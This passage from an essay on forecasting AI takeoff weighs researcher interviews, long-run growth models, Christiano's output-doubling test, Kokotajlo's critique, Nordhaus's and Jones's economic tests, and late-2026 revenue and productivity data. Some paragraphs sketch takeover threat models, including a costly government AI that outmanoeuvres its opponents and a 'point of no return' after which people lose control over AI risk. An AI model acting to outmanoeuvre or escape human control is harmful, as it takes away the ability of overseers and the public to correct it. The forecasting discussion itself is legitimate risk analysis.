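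The 2026 update also forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff. The earlier model assumed that AI could benefit from new algorithms without retraining, and adding the training time reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff, as Ord's argument would suggest. One forecaster also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the progression from automated coder to AI that matches top experts in every field take at least six months. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. For anyone who expects such a slowdown, they are minimum durations.

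### What AI researchers expect

The views of people who build AI vary as much as the models' results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

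They disagreed much more about whether this would lead to explosive growth. In sixteen of the interviews, they gave technical reasons for doubting it. Compute came up as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, including systems that outsiders haven't used. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split is therefore poor evidence for either side. Field and colleagues didn't choose the 182 people they invited at random, so the proportions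 don't describe AI researchers in general. They also held the interviews before AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

Fifteen of the 25 people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad. AI Futures Project calls a similar ability research taste. The group's 2026 update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If AI does as well at judging open-ended research, where nobody can check the answer quickly, the most common reason for expecting it to need human researchers will no longer hold.

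## Reading economic output

Economic output is the hardest measure of takeoff to fake, because AI can raise it only by doing work that somebody values. A model can score well on a benchmark just because its developers trained it on similar questions. Economists have also estimated output back to the Stone Age, so forecasters can see how suddenly growth has changed in the past. However, output measures AI's impact rather than its ability, and it lags behind improvements in that ability.

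### How growth has sped up before

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of estimated world output into growth modes, periods in which output doubles at a steady rate.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

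If another change of similar size followed, output would double about every two weeks. But two such changes are a tiny sample, and the last row is partly a forecast. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and his preferred model predicted a switch to industry's faster pace around 2020. Output instead took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson's account of how a new growth mode begins is more useful. The mode starts as a small sector that already grows at the rate the whole economy will later reach, long before it affects total output. A forecaster can look for such a sector, but most fast-growing sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

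Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one continuous curve instead of separate modes. At its core is the equation

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

where *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is positive. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047.

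An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman doesn't take his own date literally. He reads the result as a sign that output could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy could collapse.

The 2047 date also depends on treating recent growth as unusually slow. Without random shocks, output in the equation becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (*B* × growth rate) years. A 2047 date therefore implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000, which moves the date to around 2069. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly argued that slow growth tends to persist and that this delays Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40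 years.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) challenges the idea of acceleration altogether. It finds that, across countries and periods, productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. Its data span a much shorter period than Roodman's, but they cover the modern economy that AI would have to speed up.

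### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* gives the best-known definition of takeoff speed based on output. In a slow takeoff, gross world product (GWP, the world's total output in a year) doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. The full definition, which AI Impacts quotes, also has an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%).

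Christiano expects this order because he thinks weaker AI will transform the world before the most powerful systems exist. AI that can make the economy grow by 50% a year should be easier to build than AI that can make it grow by 100%, and he expects a gap of years between them.

A curve like Roodman's passes the test easily. With *B* at 0.55 and no shocks, the first four-year doubling ends more than five years before the first one-year doubling begins. But if AI is a small sector growing inside an ordinary economy, the result depends on how fast that sector grows. Suppose, as before, that AI starts at 0.1% of output and everything else grows at 3%, but let AI output multiply by *g* each year instead of doubling:

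output after *t* years = 0.999 × 1.03^*t* + 0.001 × *g*^*t*

| | AI output triples each year | AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| First one-year doubling begins | after 6.4 years | after 2.1 years |
| AI's share of output at that point | 49% | 11% |
| Growth in total output over the previous four years | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Takeoff by Christiano's test | slow | fast |

Both paths are smooth, so the test can't distinguish a gradual crossing from an abrupt one. In this example, it only shows whether AI output grows by more or less than about 3.2 times a year, and that threshold doesn't depend on AI's starting share.

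The example also assumes that AI's output simply adds to everyone else's. If people and AI produce more together than they would separately, AI will raise total growth earlier, and the four-year doubling is more likely to come first.

### Could the decisive events come first?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should stop using output to define takeoff. He considers the important event to be the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but different abilities might cause each, and one effect could take years longer than the other to appear.

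He gives several reasons why growth might come second. Speeding up the world economy means building factories and replacing many workers, which requires AI that is cheaper than people. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth it to a political faction. Rival states might keep their best AI out of the market. Wars can also be quicker than economic change, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

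Two of his scenarios show how the test could mislead. In one, useful AI spreads slowly, so people have years of warnings and argue about AI constantly, but output barely moves. Research then accelerates sharply, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, despite the years of warning. In the other, a government project suddenly produces human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, which passes through a four-year doubling much later. That takeoff counts as slow, although the warning came after the decisive event.

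Kokotajlo's historical example is weaker. By 1700, Europeans dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. Readers challenged this history, and one participant in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* came to think the industrial revolution supported the argument less than it had seemed to. On Roodman's curve, growth had been accelerating for millennia by then.

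He would judge takeoff by whether small failures give warning of big ones, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the frontier, and how strange the world has already become. These are closer to what people care about, but he admits that they have no precise measurements. In practice, output should serve as a late check, and people shouldn't wait for it before acting. Christiano's prediction is still useful because it can be proved wrong. If AI becomes able to do most work while output hardly changes, weaker AI hasn't transformed the economy as he expected.

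### Nordhaus's tests

Another approach is to look for early signs of explosive growth in national accounts. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which is close to the rate implied by Christiano's four-year doubling. In his model, growth can explode only if computers and software can readily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution above 1). When he simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity rises by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

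He then checked American data for six signs that such a process had begun.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about 100 years from a singularity |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but over 100 years away |
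| Unmeasured gains from computers appear in other industries | No |

New data update the third test. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour received 52.7% of the output of American non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for capital. This is close to what Nordhaus would have predicted from the rise he measured in capital's share, 0.47 percentage points a year. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives 80%, which would take another 70 years at that rate.

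His tests look for changes across the whole economy, so they could miss a small, fast-growing sector until late. In the tripling example, total growth is only 3.6% in the second year but 37% in the sixth, so someone watching for faster productivity growth would get a few years' warning rather than a century's. The tests are good evidence that no economic takeoff had begun by the 2010s, but poor evidence about how long one would take to arrive.

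### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones argues that growth may be slow even if AI improves quickly, because production has weak links, tasks that limit total output however well everything else goes. The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, aeroplanes and the internet spread. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion.

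Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

output multiplies by (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of output spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up about a third.

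| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. The resulting 19% rise in output is surprisingly small because their formula assumes nothing else changes, which leaves the people and machines that used to do the cognitive work idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would become 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and output would rise by 78%. Real workers would need retraining, so the actual rise should be between 19% and 78%. Even a 78% rise is less than one doubling, so for output to double repeatedly, AI would also have to take over physical work or speed up technological progress in general.

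In their full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines improve as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. American non-farm output grew by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which so far looks much more like the slow case.

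The historical inputs are shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". The bigger dispute is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which depends more on robotics than on further gains on mathematics benchmarks. In the fastest scenario Jones presented at a 2026 talk, growth reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expecting automation to happen earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

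AI could still cause sudden harm while weak links hold back output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links may bring the risks forward even as they delay the benefits, since breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. An AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system while adding almost nothing to output. Jones supports Kokotajlo's main point, though he starts from very different assumptions.

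### What the figures showed in late 2026

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI well before total output changes. Companies report it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to a filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was flat at $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026), which also notes that the companies count revenue differently.

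The total is about $131 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output, the same starting share as in the example above. It is 4.4 times the total at the start of the year. If AI output kept growing at that rate and the rest of the economy grew at 3%, the first one-year doubling would begin in about four years, and takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

But growth slowed during the year. In the spring, Todd calculated that frontier revenue was growing eightfold a year, mainly because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. He wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast after overtaking OpenAI. From the end of July to the end of October, Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion to $81 billion, or 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the one-year doubling would be nine years away and takeoff would be slow. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic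 Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that the company's filing also warned that growth might slow sharply. A few months of revenue can therefore switch the forecast between fast and slow takeoff, and Hanson's warning about fast-growing sectors applies to both extrapolations.

Investment rises before revenue because companies order computing capacity years before they sell its output. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages around $110 billion a year, somewhat more than the company's current revenue. Anthropic is clearly counting on growth, but these contracts would make sense even without an economic explosion. Investment can also falsely suggest a takeoff, since building a data centre adds to measured output even if nobody ever uses it.

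| Indicator | Latest figure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing commitments | $900.9 billion | Leads revenue |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $131 billion a year | Leads total output |
| American productivity | Up 2.4% in a year | Lags |
| Labour's share of American output | 52.7% | Lags |

Business adoption comes between revenue and productivity. A count of firms that use AI is an early sign of its spread but a poor measure of its effect, because a firm with one chatbot subscription counts as much as one that has reorganised its work around AI. Effects on profits usually come later, after firms have paid for that reorganisation. Profits per unit of output at American non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but prices, wages and demand all affect that figure, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

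Productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter, the fastest since 2020, but a single quarter is little evidence of a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate for the whole year, which the agency revised to 2.4% within weeks. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. If AI is raising productivity, the effect is still too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

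### Interest rates and the price of computing

Markets might register a coming takeoff before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow more. Both push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Economists often summarise the link as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

where θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 19% gives 20%.

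Investors' uncertainty weakens the signal considerably. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will average 19% over the next decade and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%. The rate on a ten-year bond then rises only from 3% to 3.9%. If the chance of fast growth is 50%, the rate rises to 8.3%. These increases are smaller than a simple average would suggest because a safe bond is worth more if growth stays slow and people are poorer, so that outcome has more influence on the bond's price.

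Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely soon, but they don't rule out a one-in-ten chance. High rates are ambiguous too, because government borrowing can raise them. Fear of a catastrophe can as well, since people who doubt they will live to spend their savings also save less. Investors may also be wrong about AI, as traders were about FrontierMath.

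The rental price of AI chips is a more specific signal. Todd expects it to move towards the value of the work one more AI worker could do. In spring 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run around ten workers at the level of GPT-5, while a typical American office worker costs about $50 an hour. If AI could fully replace such a worker and chips were still scarce, the rent could rise at least 25-fold to match that wage. Chip rents had usually fallen by about 30% a year as hardware improved. A chip shortage alone can raise them for a few months, but a sustained rise on that scale would mean customers were willing to pay human wages for AI work, probably well before the effect appeared in GWP.
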